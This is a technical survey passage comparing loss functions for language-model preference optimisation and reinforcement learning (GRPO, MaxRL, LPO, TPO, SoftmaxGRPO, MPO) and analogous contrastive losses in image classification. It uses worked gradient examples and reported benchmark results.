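Subtracting the mean doesn't change a softmax, so the target is softmax(r/α), with α equal to whatever the method divides by. GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A variant called Dr. GRPO doesn't divide at all, so α = 1. MaxRL, from *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), divides by the group's mean reward. For a group of eight with rewards of 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, the correct responses' combined target share is:

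| Correct responses | Share when sampled | Dr. GRPO | GRPO | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 12.5% | 28% | 75% | 99.8% |
| 4 of 8 | 50% | 73% | 88% | 88% |
| 7 of 8 | 87.5% | 95% | 99% | 96% |

GRPO has a sharp target whenever the group is nearly unanimous in either direction. MaxRL's target is sharpest when successes are rare.

The equality holds only at the sampling policy, and Qu and colleagues show that the error grows in proportion to how far the policy has drifted from it. A single gradient can also be consistent with more than one target. With correct-or-incorrect rewards, MaxRL's first step is equally a forward KL step towards a target that splits all the probability evenly among the correct responses. In a group of four with two correct, both targets give a push of 0.25, up for each correct response and down for each incorrect one. The softmax of rewards is therefore a useful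 description of these methods, but the first update alone doesn't prove that it is their target.

### Projecting onto the target

Listwise Policy Optimization (LPO) makes the target explicit and keeps correcting towards it as the policy moves. Qu and colleagues define the target as the set of shares w that maximises

Σ w_i · r_i − α · KL(w ‖ s_old),

where s_old holds the shares before the update. This is the KL-regularised objective from the start of the report, restricted to K responses, with the sampling policy as the reference. The solution is w_i ∝ s_old,i · exp(r_i/α). For a freshly sampled group, all the old shares are equal and w is the same softmax of rewards that InfoNCA uses. *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (2018) used targets of this exponential form in earlier reinforcement learning, with estimated action values in place of the group's rewards.

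α determines the final policy in InfoNCA, but in LPO it only sets how fast the policy concentrates on the highest-reward responses, because each LPO round uses the latest policy as its reference. After n exact rounds over all possible responses, the policy is proportional to π_0 · exp(n · r/α), where π_0 is the initial policy. In this ideal case, responses with equal rewards keep their original probability ratio.

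LPO can close the gap to the target in two ways. Minimising the forward divergence KL(w ‖ s) gives the derivative s_i − w_i, as in InfoNCA. No derivative can exceed 1 in size, the derivatives add up to zero, and they vanish when the shares match. Minimising the reverse divergence KL(s ‖ w) gives

s_i · (d_i − d̄),  with  d_i = v_i − log w_i,

where d̄ is the average of d_i weighted by the policy's shares. These derivatives also add up to zero and vanish at the target, but the factor s_i makes them small for any response that the policy has nearly abandoned. Suppose A, C and D have scores of 2, 1 and 0, in line with their rewards at α = 1, while B's score has collapsed to −5:

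| Projection | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | +0.265 | −0.399 | +0.098 | +0.036 |
| Reverse KL | +0.003 | −0.004 | +0.001 | +0.000 |

The forward version pushes the lost good response up 94 times as hard.

Qu and colleagues use this to bound how far a good response's share can fall. If a response's target share is at least a, and the forward divergence is at most D, then its actual share is greater than a · exp(−D/a − 1). For a target of 0.399 and a divergence of 0.1, the actual share is at least 0.114. The bound is loose, since it guarantees only 37% of the target even when the match is perfect, and it weakens quickly for small targets. It also covers only the sampled group, so it doesn't protect a correct solution that the policy failed to sample.

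An older alternative, pointwise projection, minimises −Σ w_i · log π(y_i), which treats each response separately. Every coefficient pushes its response's probability up, and none shrinks as the policy approaches the target. When Qu and colleagues kept the target but switched to this loss, performance on mathematics problems fell severely, which suggests that a good target is not enough if the responses don't compete for shares of probability.

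### LPO against its policy-gradient counterparts

Qu and colleagues compared each policy-gradient method with an LPO version that used the same α, so that only the projection differed. They trained two models on the MATH dataset with groups of eight responses, then tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. In each cell below, the first number is the average accuracy of a single sample. The second is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, averaged over the four benchmarks where k was 4 or 32.

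| Model and source of α | Policy gradient | LPO, forward KL | LPO, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, GRPO | 32.5 / 42.1 | 35.3 / 46.1 | 35.0 / 42.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, Dr. GRPO | 32.2 / 42.2 | 33.4 / 42.5 | 32.9 / 43.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, MaxRL | 32.4 / 42.8 | 35.0 / 45.6 | 33.6 / 45.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, GRPO | 47.6 / 54.5 | 50.3 / 58.3 | 48.7 / 56.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, Dr. GRPO | 49.1 / 60.4 | 49.5 / 59.4 | 47.7 / 56.9 |
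| Qwen3 8B, MaxRL | 48.6 / 58.2 | 50.5 / 63.1 | 50.6 / 60.3 |

The forward version improved single-sample accuracy in all six rows and pass@k in five. In training curves on mathematics, logic, programming and geometry problems, its pass@k was higher than the policy gradient's in all 15 comparisons and higher than the reverse version's in 13. This is consistent with its stronger push on neglected responses. With a 14-billion-parameter model on a larger dataset, forward LPO needed 70 steps to reach the best accuracy that GRPO achieved in 200.

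The results for reverse LPO are harder to interpret. When Qu and colleagues made only one update per batch on a number puzzle, its training curve was almost indistinguishable from GRPO's, as the theory predicts. The main runs used two updates per batch, so the two methods differ only once the policy has moved slightly away from the one that generated the samples. Reverse LPO's 2.5-point lead with the 1.7B model seems large for such a small difference, and some of it may be noise between runs.

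### Kaddour's target

Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, arrived independently at a similar forward KL method (TPO). It standardises the rewards within the group, as GRPO does, and sets

q_i ∝ p_i · exp(A_i),

where p_i is response i's probability under the sampling policy, divided by the total for the group. The policy's own shares are normalised probabilities too, whereas LPO uses ratios to the sampling policy.

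Both losses have the same minimum, but they weight responses differently before reaching it. Suppose a group has two responses, one 100 times as likely as the other, and only the unlikely one is correct. Forward LPO with GRPO's α pushes the correct response up with a strength of 0.38, while TPO does so with a strength of 0.06. TPO's weighting further reduces the influence of unlikely responses, which the sampling policy already produces rarely.

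TPO still outperformed GRPO when successes were rare. Kaddour trained small transformers to transform ten-symbol sequences, rewarding only perfect answers. Given the same prompts, TPO ended with errors in 7.4% of sequences and GRPO in 50.4%. Removing p_i from the target raised TPO's error rate above 99%. That version trains the responses' actual probabilities to follow the rewards. It is the reference-free loss that *REFA* criticises, so the result gives that criticism some empirical support.

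Having a target to stop at also made reusing samples safer. When Kaddour varied the number of passes over each batch from 1 to 16, TPO's final error stayed below 2.3%, while GRPO's ranged from 1.1% to 37.6% with no clear pattern.

With language models of 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, TPO and GRPO both finished at about 85–87% on school mathematics. On graph colouring, however, Qwen3 1.7B scored about 0.96 with TPO and stayed near zero with GRPO.

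Standardising can turn a judge's rounding error into a strong preference, a drawback Kaddour acknowledges. If one response in a group of eight scores 0.001 and the rest score 0, the exponential factor favours that response by about 20 to 1, just as if it had scored 1.

### Which prompts get the training signal

Hernandez, Koo and colleagues (2026), in *SoftmaxGRPO*, keep GRPO's training procedure and change only the advantages:

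A_i = K · t_i − 1,  with t = softmax(r/α).

For the example group at α = 1, the SoftmaxGRPO advantages are +0.60 for A and B, −0.41 for C and −0.78 for D. Dividing them by K gives t_i − 1/K, so the first update is the same as a forward LPO step. Later updates differ because SoftmaxGRPO keeps its advantages fixed and relies on clipping and a KL penalty to limit how far the policy moves.

Hernandez and colleagues are mainly interested in how the advantages divide the signal between easy and hard prompts. If rewards are 0 or 1 and p is the policy's chance of solving a prompt, each method's average update is a weight times ∇p. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, maximises p, so its weight is 1. Maximum likelihood maximises log p, so its weight is 1/p.

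MaxRL lies between these two. It averages the gradient of log π over the correct responses only, dividing by their number rather than by K. Any correct response is a fair draw from the policy's correct responses, and the average gradient over those is ∇log p. The estimate is zero if the group contains no correct response, so its expected value is

[1 − (1 − p)^K] · ∇log p = Σ_k (1/k) · ∇pass@k,  for k from 1 to K.

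With K = 1, only ∇p remains, which is the gradient of ordinary reinforcement learning. As K grows, the sum approaches the gradient of log p. More samples therefore change what MaxRL optimises as well as making the gradient less noisy. In practice, MaxRL also subtracts a baseline and skips groups without a success, which reduces the number of terms to K − 1. *RL2ML* (2026) keeps this exact match between objective and estimator for its own range of objectives between the two extremes.

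SoftmaxGRPO reaches the same range by changing α. In a large group, a correct response has an exponentiated reward of e^(1/α) and an incorrect one has 1, so the average is 1 − p + p · e^(1/α). The difference between their advantages is the weight:

(e^(1/α) − 1) / (1 − p + p · e^(1/α)).

A large α makes the weight nearly constant, and a small α brings it close to 1/p. For a finite group, the limit as α approaches zero is exactly MaxRL with K − 1 terms. The table gives each method's weight relative to its weight on a prompt that the policy solves half the time, assuming large groups except for MaxRL.

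| Method | p = 10% | p = 50% | p = 90% | p = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 1.67 | 1 | 1.67 | 5.03 |
| SoftmaxGRPO, α = 1 | 1.59 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| SoftmaxGRPO, α = 0.3 | 3.92 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| MaxRL, K = 8 | 2.63 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Maximum likelihood | 5.00 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

GRPO's weight rises again on prompts that the policy almost always answers correctly. The higher weight may not waste gradient, because ∇p can shrink at the same time, so Hernandez and colleagues measured the gradients. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, prompts with a pass rate of at least 90% accounted for 36.4% of GRPO's gradient and 10.0% of SoftmaxGRPO's.

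The effect on accuracy was smaller. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and answers checked exactly, SoftmaxGRPO scored 75.8% to GRPO's 73.5% on GSM8K, 58.1% to 57.7% on a number puzzle and 51.8% to 50.9% on harder mathematics. When the reward was only a rough measure of similarity to a reference answer, it led by 7.0, 3.3 and 1.2 points.

Low temperatures worked best. With groups of eight on GSM8K, accuracy stayed between 75.0% and 75.8% for α from 0.1 to 0.5, then fell to 61.1% at α = 1 and 52.5% at α = 10. But a high α also shrinks every advantage. If half the group is correct, a correct response has an advantage of 0.93 at α = 0.3 and 0.05 at α = 10, while the strength of the KL penalty stays the same. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the target's shape.

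Graded rewards complicate the theory. In very large groups, SoftmaxGRPO maximises the logarithm of the average of exp(r/α). If the rewards are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², this is proportional to μ + σ²/(2α), so the lower the temperature α, the more this objective favours a policy with more varied rewards over one with the same average. In finite groups with three or more reward levels, Hernandez and colleagues prove that the average update is generally not the gradient of any single objective.

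The suggested values of the temperature α are between 0.1 and 0.3 for rewards that run from 0 to 1. Other scales need other values, and the spread of the rewards is a better guide than their range. For normally distributed rewards in a large group, setting α to the standard deviation makes the weighted group as informative as 37% of its responses weighted equally. Halving α reduces this figure to less than 2%, and most of the group then has almost no influence on the target.

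## When several good responses share one softmax

At the example's scores, the soft-label loss lowers A's score (the loss has a derivative of +0.135 with respect to it), although no response in the group is better than A. The shares in a softmax add up to one, so B's share can grow only if other shares shrink, and A's is the largest of those. Anyone designing a loss that puts two positives in the same softmax therefore has to decide how they compete.

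### Three losses for two positives

Let m be the number of positives, s_i response i's softmax share in the whole group, and N the sum of the negatives' exponentiated scores. The example has scores of 1 for A, 0 for B and C, and −1 for D, so N = 1.37.

The simplest choice is to average the positives' log shares, with every response in every denominator:

L = −(1/m) · Σ log s_i.

We call this the equal-share loss. It is the softmax loss obtained from the Cox formula for ties, with a target of 1/m for each positive and 0 for each negative. Its derivative is again the share minus the target, which is 0.534 − 0.5 = +0.034 for A and 0.197 − 0.5 = −0.303 for B.

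The set-level loss adds the positives' shares before taking the logarithm. With S for the combined share,

L = −log S = LSE(all scores) − LSE(positives' scores).

Gupta and colleagues use this loss in Multi-Preference Optimization (MPO). In their theory of choice, S is the probability that the winner is a positive. The derivative of the first LSE is s_i. The derivative of the second is q_i = s_i/S, which is the response's share among the positives alone. A positive therefore gets

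s_i − q_i = −(1 − S) · q_i.

Here S is 0.731, which gives −0.197 for A and −0.072 for B.

The remaining choice is to average the one-against-many loss over the positives, which keeps each positive out of the others' denominators:

L = −(1/m) · Σ log p_i,  with  p_i = exp(u_i) / [exp(u_i) + N].

Leng and colleagues extend S-DPO to groups in this way. The derivative for a positive is −(1 − p_i)/m, where p_i is its share of the total against the negatives and m is the number of positives. A's share against C and D is 66.5% and B's is 42.2%, so their derivatives are −0.167 and −0.289. Each negative appears in all m denominators, and its derivative is the average of its shares in them.

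| Loss | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-share | +0.034 | −0.303 | +0.197 | +0.072 |
| Set-level | −0.197 | −0.072 | +0.197 | +0.072 |
| One against many, averaged | −0.167 | −0.289 | +0.334 | +0.123 |

Only the equal-share loss pushes A down. The set-level loss pushes both good responses up, but it pushes A 2.7 times as hard as B, even though A is already ahead. The one-against-many loss also pushes both up, but B more than A. It pushes the negatives down harder too, because it compares each positive with them separately.

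The losses treat A and B differently only once their scores differ. At the start of training, when all four scores are zero, the equal-share and set-level losses both give each positive a gradient of −0.25 and each negative +0.25, and the one-against-many loss gives −0.33 and +0.33.

### How the equal-share loss contains the set-level loss

The first two rows of the table have the same derivatives for C and D. This is no accident. Since s_i = S · q_i, the equal-share loss splits into two parts:

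−(1/m) · Σ log s_i = −log S − (1/m) · Σ log q_i.

The first part is the set-level loss. The second part is a softmax loss among the positives only, with a target of 1/m for each. This second part contributes +0.231 for A and −0.231 for B, which changes A's value from −0.197 to +0.034.

The equal-share loss lowers a positive's score whenever its share of the softmax exceeds 1/m, so the threshold falls as the number of positives, m, grows. With eight positives and eight negatives, and all other scores at zero, the loss starts to lower a positive's score once it exceeds only log(15/7) ≈ 0.76. At β = 1, the response is then about twice as likely as under the reference model.

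The set-level loss is never larger than the averaged one-against-many loss, which is never larger than the equal-share loss. This is because a positive's share of the whole group is at most its share against the negatives alone, which is at most the positives' combined share. In the example, the three losses are 0.31, 0.63 and 1.13 respectively. With two positives, the equal-share loss can't fall below log 2 ≈ 0.69, while the other two can approach zero, so their training curves are not comparable.

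### A runaway leader

The set-level loss falls towards zero as the combined share of the positives approaches 100%. Gupta and colleagues prove that this happens as the negatives' probabilities go to zero. That condition doesn't determine how the positives split their combined share, and the gradient is largest for whichever positive already has the largest share.

The push on a positive's score u is proportional to exp(u), so if each score can move freely in many small steps, exp(−u) falls at the same rate for A and B. The difference between exp(−u_B) and exp(−u_A) therefore stays at its initial value of 1 − 0.37 = 0.63. Because exp(−u_A) can't go below zero, exp(−u_B) never drops below 0.63, and B's score never rises above 0.46. When the positives' combined share reaches 99.3%, A's score is 3.6 and B's is 0.4. The gap between B and the other two responses, C and D, grows mainly because their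 scores fall. In a real network the responses share parameters, so B's score may also rise because of wording it shares with A.

A more extreme case shows what happens to a good response whose softmax probability has fallen close to zero during training. Let A's score be 4 and B's −3, with C and D unchanged.

| Loss | Value | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-share | 3.53 | +0.475 | −0.499 | +0.018 | +0.007 |
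| Set-level | 0.02 | −0.024 | −0.00002 | +0.018 | +0.007 |
| One against many, averaged | 1.69 | −0.012 | −0.482 | +0.362 | +0.133 |

B now scores below both bad responses, yet the set-level loss is close to its minimum. The gradient that raises B's score is more than 20,000 times as large under the one-against-many loss as under the set-level loss.

This weak push on low-scoring positives can be useful when a lucky guess or a poor response ends up among the positives. If the policy gives such a response a low score, the set-level loss barely raises it. The other two losses push the lowest-scoring positive up the most, so they raise this response more than they raise any real solution.

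### The same problem in image classification

Image recognition researchers faced this choice several years earlier. In *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020) trained networks to turn images into vectors, so that images of the same class lie close together and those of different classes far apart. Each image in a batch is the anchor in turn. The other images of its class are its positives, and the rest are its negatives. An image's score is the dot product of its vector with the anchor's, divided by a temperature.

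*Supervised Contrastive Learning* compares two losses, named for where the sum over positives sits relative to the logarithm. The "out" loss has the sum outside and is the equal-share loss. The "in" loss has it inside and is the set-level loss plus a constant, log m. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a network trained with the "out" loss classified 78.7% of test images correctly, compared with 67.4% for one trained with the "in" loss. The "out" loss became widely known as SupCon.

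Khosla and colleagues explain the gap in two ways. First, "out" is never smaller than "in", so they expect it to be the better loss. This argument is weak, since doubling any positive loss also makes it larger. Second, they point to the gradient. With "in", each positive's pull depends on its current score, so an unrepresentative positive can dominate, whereas "out" gives every positive the same target, 1/m. They add that the two gradients coincide when all positives have the same vector, which matches the start of training in the example.

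Barbano, Dufumier and colleagues (2022), in *Unbiased Supervised Contrastive Learning*, describe the same losses as smooth versions of simple conditions. The "in" loss requires only that the highest-scoring positive score above the highest-scoring negative, so a single good match satisfies it, which they suggest explains its poor results. The "out" loss requires every positive to score above every negative, but it also implicitly requires all positives to score equally, which has nothing to do with the negatives.

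Barbano and colleagues drop the hidden condition and keep the comparisons with the negatives. They also add a margin ε, so each positive competes as if its score were lower by ε:

L = −Σ log { exp(u_i) / [exp(u_i − ε) + N] }.

With ε = 0, this is the one-against-many loss, summed over the positives instead of averaged. With ε = 1, A gets the same gradient that B gets without a margin, so A's gradient takes longer to shrink. The margin works like the threshold τ in the Rao–Kupper loss for a win, but covers several negatives.

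### SINCERE and repulsion within a class

In *SINCERE*, Feeney and Hughes (2023) call the competition between positives intra-class repulsion. In SupCon, the coefficient on a positive lies between −1/m and 1 − 1/m, and when it is above zero, it pushes two images of the same class apart. Their loss leaves the other positives out of the denominator, which keeps the coefficient between −1 and 0. It is the same as the loss of Barbano and colleagues with no margin, but is derived differently.

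That route is a guessing game like the one behind InfoNCA. A batch contains several images from a target class, and the rest come from other classes. Someone reveals all the target images but one, and the player has to find the last. Let ρ(x) be how likely image x is under the target class divided by how likely it is under the others. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the last target is image i is

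ρ(x_i) / [ρ(x_i) + Σ ρ(x_n)],

where the sum covers the images from other classes. The revealed images contribute the same factor to every possible answer, so they cancel. The player has no reason to count them as rivals.

Feeney and Hughes conclude that SupCon lacks a coherent probabilistic basis. That is true for their game, but the equal-share loss is right for a game in which someone picks one of the m positives at random and asks which it was. The best possible answer gives each positive probability 1/m, and the positives compete because only one of them is the answer. We can't determine from the mathematics which game a training loss should copy.

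The researchers measured how far apart the classes end up on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They compared each test image with its nearest training image from its own class and its nearest from another class. The median similarities differed by 0.27 with SupCon and 0.85 with SINCERE, on a scale where identical directions score 1. Networks trained with the two losses did not differ significantly in accuracy on their training classes. But when the researchers reused the networks for six new tasks, SINCERE beat SupCon on all of them, by between 0.7 and 6.9 percentage points.

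Removing the repulsion affected accuracy much less than choosing "out" over "in" did in the earlier work. On images, neglecting some positives seems to hurt accuracy more than the repulsion does.

### Why a policy may behave differently

These results may not carry over to language models, mainly because neglect has different consequences there. A classifier must recognise every dog, so it is likely to misclassify a dog it places far from the others. A policy gives one response at a time, so if it reliably gives A and never gives the equally good B, many users lose nothing.

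The scores also differ in range. The image vectors have length 1, so the magnitude of a score can't exceed the inverse of the temperature. An implicit score has no lower limit, so a good response can become so unlikely that the policy almost never produces it. If an image gets little pull from one anchor, other anchors of its class can still pull it closer, whereas a response's only anchor is its prompt.

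Finally, the image researchers discard the network's last layers after training and fit a new classifier on the output of the remaining layers. They need useful vectors, so the exact scores hardly matter, whereas a policy's scores determine what it generates. Feeney and Hughes also note that they tested only images and one network architecture.

### Is lowering a good response a mistake?

If the target is π*, equally rewarded responses need equal scores, so the gap between A's score and B's has to close. Softmax losses constrain only the differences between scores, so lowering A's score closes the gap as well as raising B's does. The positive derivative for A means that A's score is too far above B's, not that the policy generates A too often.

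The equal-share loss matches π* only on the positives, and only if their rewards are equal. Its target for every negative is zero, so it keeps widening the gap between the negatives' scores and those of the positives without limit. If a split at the mean puts responses with rewards of 2 and 1.3 among the positives, their scores differ by 0.7 under π* at α = β = 1, but the equal-share loss pushes that difference towards zero. A soft-label loss with the actual rewards avoids both errors, provided the rewards are trustworthy.

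When any good answer will do, as when a checker marks a single answer to a mathematics problem, the way the positives divide their combined share does not affect the result. Equalising them is then wasted effort, and it can do harm. In the extreme case above, the two good responses have 97.6% of the total share. A small step on the equal-share loss lowers that figure, because it pushes A down far harder than C or D. If the scores move independently, a step on either of the other losses raises it.

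The set-level loss fits this goal most closely. If the group contained every possible response, the scores were plain log-probabilities and β were 1, S would be the policy's chance of answering correctly, and −log S would be the maximum likelihood objective from the previous section. But a developer who wants the policy to keep several good solutions available has a reason to raise B, and the one-against-many loss does so without lowering A. It treats "good" as a standard that each response meets separately, as an answer checker does.

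### Competition inside the model

Leaving B out of A's denominator removes the competition between A and B from the loss, but not from the policy, because the policy's probabilities over all possible texts must still sum to one.

Dinh and Niehues (2026), in *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity*, study this second kind of competition. A language model chooses each token (a word or part of one) with a softmax over its vocabulary. The German "Ich werde anfangen" can be correctly translated as "I will begin" or "I will start", but "begin" and "start" can't both have a probability near 1. A model that has learned both translations therefore gives each a lower probability than a model that has learned only one would give that one.

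Suppose the reference model gives "begin" 60% and "start" 40%. These add up to 100%, so no policy can raise both implicit scores above zero, whatever the loss. If "begin" rises to 70%, "start" falls to 30% or less. Longer responses have more room to rise together. If each solution in a group has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, the policy could make all of them a million times as likely and still use almost none of the total probability. Two solutions that begin with the same text still compete at the first word where they differ, because raising the probability of one word there lowers the probability of the other.

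Dinh and Niehues study how to predict translation quality, and their results show how misleading split probability can be. For a 7-billion-parameter translation model and nine language pairs, the correlation between a translation's probability and its estimated quality was between 0.15 and 0.18. Their earlier method credits each likely token with the combined probability of all the likely alternatives, much as the set-level loss adds the shares of the positives, and this raised the correlation to between 0.37 and 0.60. Their new method, which adds a separate output layer that scores each token independently with a sigmoid, reached 0.39 to 0.57.

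The extra layer only scores text. The original softmax still generates it, because sampling needs probabilities that sum to one. A training loss can therefore avoid contrasting B with A, but where the two compete for probability at the same next word, changing the loss's denominator cannot make both more likely.

### Weighted MPO

MPO distinguishes among positives, and among negatives, only by their current scores. Gupta and colleagues also propose a weighted version, W-MPO, which adds to each response's score a multiple of its reward's deviation from the group mean. This is meant to give exceptionally good and exceptionally bad responses more influence.

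The paper defines the deviation in two ways. The main text uses its absolute size. One appendix and the detailed algorithm use the signed deviation, which is negative for responses below the mean. The two versions agree on the positives' weights, but they treat the negatives in opposite ways. In the example, the mean reward is 1.25, so the deviations are +0.75 for A and B, −0.25 for C and −1.25 for D. With a multiplier of 1, the derivatives are:

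| Version | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPO, no weights | −0.197 | −0.072 | +0.197 | +0.072 |
| Absolute deviations | −0.180 | −0.066 | +0.123 | +0.123 |
| Signed deviations | −0.074 | −0.027 | +0.089 | +0.012 |

Absolute deviations raise the push on D, the worst response, from 0.072 to 0.123, as intended. Signed deviations instead reduce it to 0.012, so the clearest example of a bad answer has almost no effect on training.

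In a group of two, both responses are equally far from the mean, so absolute deviations cancel and the loss reduces to ordinary DPO. Signed deviations instead add the reward gap to the winner's lead. This is DPO with an offset, but with the offset's sign reversed, so the policy needs a smaller lead to reach the same loss when the preference is clearer. With a reward gap of 2 and equal scores, the winner's derivative is −0.12 instead of DPO's −0.50.

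The code that Gupta and colleagues print uses absolute deviations, so the higher win rates they report for W-MPO over MPO presumably come from that version. Anyone who implements the method from the algorithm listing would get the other version. The scale of the deviations also matters, and a badly chosen value lowered one model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 20.3% to 14.4%.

Weighting does little to stop A from pulling further ahead of B. The two have the same reward and therefore the same weight, so A still gets 2.7 times B's push in every row.

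### The assumption in MPO's bias theorem

Gupta and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for using more responses. They define alignment bias as the difference between the average of a measurable attribute, such as response length, under the trained policy and its average over all acceptable responses. They prove that with k positives per prompt, the expected bias is at most σ/√k, where σ is the attribute's largest standard deviation for any prompt. If that standard deviation is 100 words for length, the bound is 50 words with four positives and 25 with sixteen.

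The proof starts from the standard fact that the average length of k independent samples typically differs from the true average by about σ/√k. It then sets the policy's average length equal to the samples' average. The whole theorem depends on this step, but the MPO loss does not justify it.

Suppose a prompt has two positives, one of 100 words and one of 300, for an average of 200. The set-level loss can approach zero with nearly all the probability on either answer, so the policy's average length could be close to 100 or 300 words. More samples don't help if the policy concentrates on one of them, and the gradient pushes it to do so. The proof doesn't use the negatives.

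The assumption suits ordinary fine-tuning on the positives much better. A model with enough capacity that maximises the likelihood of k distinct responses gives each of them probability 1/k, so its average does equal the sample average. The theorem is therefore a reason to collect more good responses, but not a reason to prefer MPO over any other way of using them.

### A soft maximum with a temperature

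The set-level loss can also be written as a DPO loss between two groups:

−log S = −log σ[LSE(positives) − LSE(negatives)].

In the example, the soft maximum is 1.31 for the positives and 0.31 for the negatives, so the loss is −log σ(1) = 0.31. The mean-margin loss has the same form but uses averages instead of soft maxima.

*DGPO* (2026) builds on this form and adds a temperature τ to each soft maximum:

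τ · log Σ exp(u_i/τ).

As τ approaches zero, this becomes the highest score in the set. As τ grows, it approaches the average score plus a constant, τ · log m. The temperature controls how the loss divides its gradient among the positives. A gets 98% of it at τ = 0.25, 73% at τ = 1 and 56% at τ = 4. A high temperature for the positives would spread the gradient more evenly among them, and a low one for the negatives would keep it concentrated on those with the highest scores. However, if the two sides have different temperatures or set sizes, the constants no longer cancel, and one side gets an advantage unrelated to its scores.

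The method starts from 817 mathematics problems and has a model write a reversed version of each, for example asking for the total given the average instead of the average given the total. Another model writes three solutions to each problem. Each problem's own solutions are its positives, and the solutions to its reversed version are its negatives. A solution's score is its average log-probability per token, without a reference model. A small extra network estimates how well the solution fits the direction of the question and adjusts the score accordingly.

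At moderate temperatures, most of the gradient from *DGPO*'s group loss goes to the solution that is already most likely under the policy. *DGPO* is therefore accurate when it describes the soft maximum as a smooth way of selecting the higher-scoring responses, but not when it presents the loss as a way to encourage diverse reasoning.

The experiments give the aggregation little support. A 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 22.0% on five benchmarks before training and 24.7% after training with the full method. Removing the extra network leaves little more than the group loss, and the average was then 21.8%. Of the full method's 2.7-point gain, 2.0 points came from a single benchmark of 30 competition problems, on which accuracy rose from 0% to 10%, or three problems.

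### Keeping the supervision without the competition

An experiment on recommender systems isolates the effect of competition more cleanly. *Training with Missed Targets in Generative Recommendation* (Wang, Shi and Zheng, 2026) considers a system in which a generator proposes a list of items for each user and a second model, the reranker, orders them. The generator misses some of the items that the user went on to choose. Developers can add these missed items to the list while training the reranker, although the items won't be there when the system runs.

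With the equal-share loss, the appended items compete with the proposed ones for probability. In one case, the generator proposed 126 items, including one that the user chose, and missed two others that the user also chose. The two appended items began with 0.011% of the reranker's probability, and the loss's target for them was 66.7%.

Wang, Shi and Zheng split this loss into three terms: one for the ranking among the proposed items, one for the ranking among the appended items, and one for the division of total probability between the two groups. They remove only the last term by adding a common shift to all the appended scores and choosing the shift that minimises the loss. The division of probability then always matches its target, so the last term is constant and has no gradient. In practice, they train on the first two terms.

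Removing the competition improved the ranking of the proposed items by 7.8% to 22.2% on video game purchase data, across four preplanned comparisons that tested two kinds of reranker, each with and without the ranking term for appended items. On a second dataset, about advertisements, the advantage was clear after 60 passes over the data but shrank or vanished after 240. It was uncertain when training was stopped using data from a separate set of users. Competition may therefore do most of its damage early in training, before the model has learned to divide the probability as the loss requires.

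Shifting the appended scores at the start of training, so that the group began with the share that the loss demanded, improved the results with competition and left the results without it unchanged. This is strong evidence that the division of probability was the cause.

Unlike the system in this setting, a policy can generate any of the responses it trains on. Suppose A, C and D were the proposed items and B the appended one. If proposed and appended items no longer competed, B would be alone in its group and get no gradient. That is sensible for an item the system will never show, but not for a good answer the policy ought to learn. B still needs to score higher than C and D, and the one-against-many loss keeps those comparisons while dropping the one with A.

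The closest parallel in preference optimisation is a group that mixes the policy's own samples with solutions from a person or a stronger model. The policy may assign these outside solutions extremely low probability. With implicit scores, an outside solution still starts with the same share of the softmax as the other responses. Without a reference model, an outside solution can start with almost no share, and an equal-share loss then lowers the scores of the policy's own correct answers until the shares match.

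## Keeping good responses likely and varied

Most of the losses so far depend only on differences between scores, and they decrease as the gap between good and bad responses grows. That gap can grow even when the good responses become less likely along with the bad ones, or when the policy settles on a few good responses and stops producing the rest.

### How the loss can fall while good responses disappear

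Suppose training starts with all four scores in the example at zero and ends with A and B at −1 and C and D at −3. The all-pairs, mean-margin and set-level losses each fall from 0.69 to 0.13, even though A and B have become 22,000 times less likely. With β = 0.1, a score of −1 means that a response's log-probability has dropped by 10.

This likelihood decline happens in practice. Chen, He and colleagues saw the probability of preferred responses fall under both DPO and their own InfoNCA. Leng and colleagues trained OLMo-3-7B with four group losses: mean-margin, all-pairs, set-level and one-against-many. The positives' scores dropped sharply under all four when there was no NLL term to raise the positives' probability directly. Adding the term largely prevented the drop.

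A fall in the probability of a group's best response can be legitimate. At the KL-regularised optimum, a response's log-probability changes by r/α − log Z, so it rises only if its reward r exceeds α log Z, a kind of soft average of the rewards for everything the reference model might write. The best of four poor samples may fall below this threshold. But if correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, α log Z is below 1 whenever the reference model makes any mistakes. Every correct answer should then become more likely. If one becomes less likely, training has gone wrong, even if the margin between correct and wrong answers is wide.

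### How a bad response drags a good one down

Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the winner's and loser's log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. A small DPO step moves the parameters along g_w − g_l, so the two log-probabilities change in proportion to

winner: ‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l
loser: g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖².

The winner's change minus the loser's is ‖g_w − g_l‖², so the margin never shrinks. But the winner becomes less likely whenever g_w·g_l is larger than ‖g_w‖². For example, if g_w has length 1, g_l has length 2 and their dot product is 1.6, the winner's log-probability changes by −0.6 units and the loser's by −2.4, so the margin grows by 1.8 even though both responses become less likely.

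This can happen only when the gradients point in similar directions and the loser's is longer. Similar directions are likely when the responses share much of their wording or reasoning. A calculation in *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) suggests that training itself can lengthen the loser's gradient. For a token with probability p, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the model's raw output scores has a total size of 2(1 − p). That is 0.02 for a token at 99% and 1.8 for one at 10%, so lowering the loser's probability tends to lengthen its gradient.

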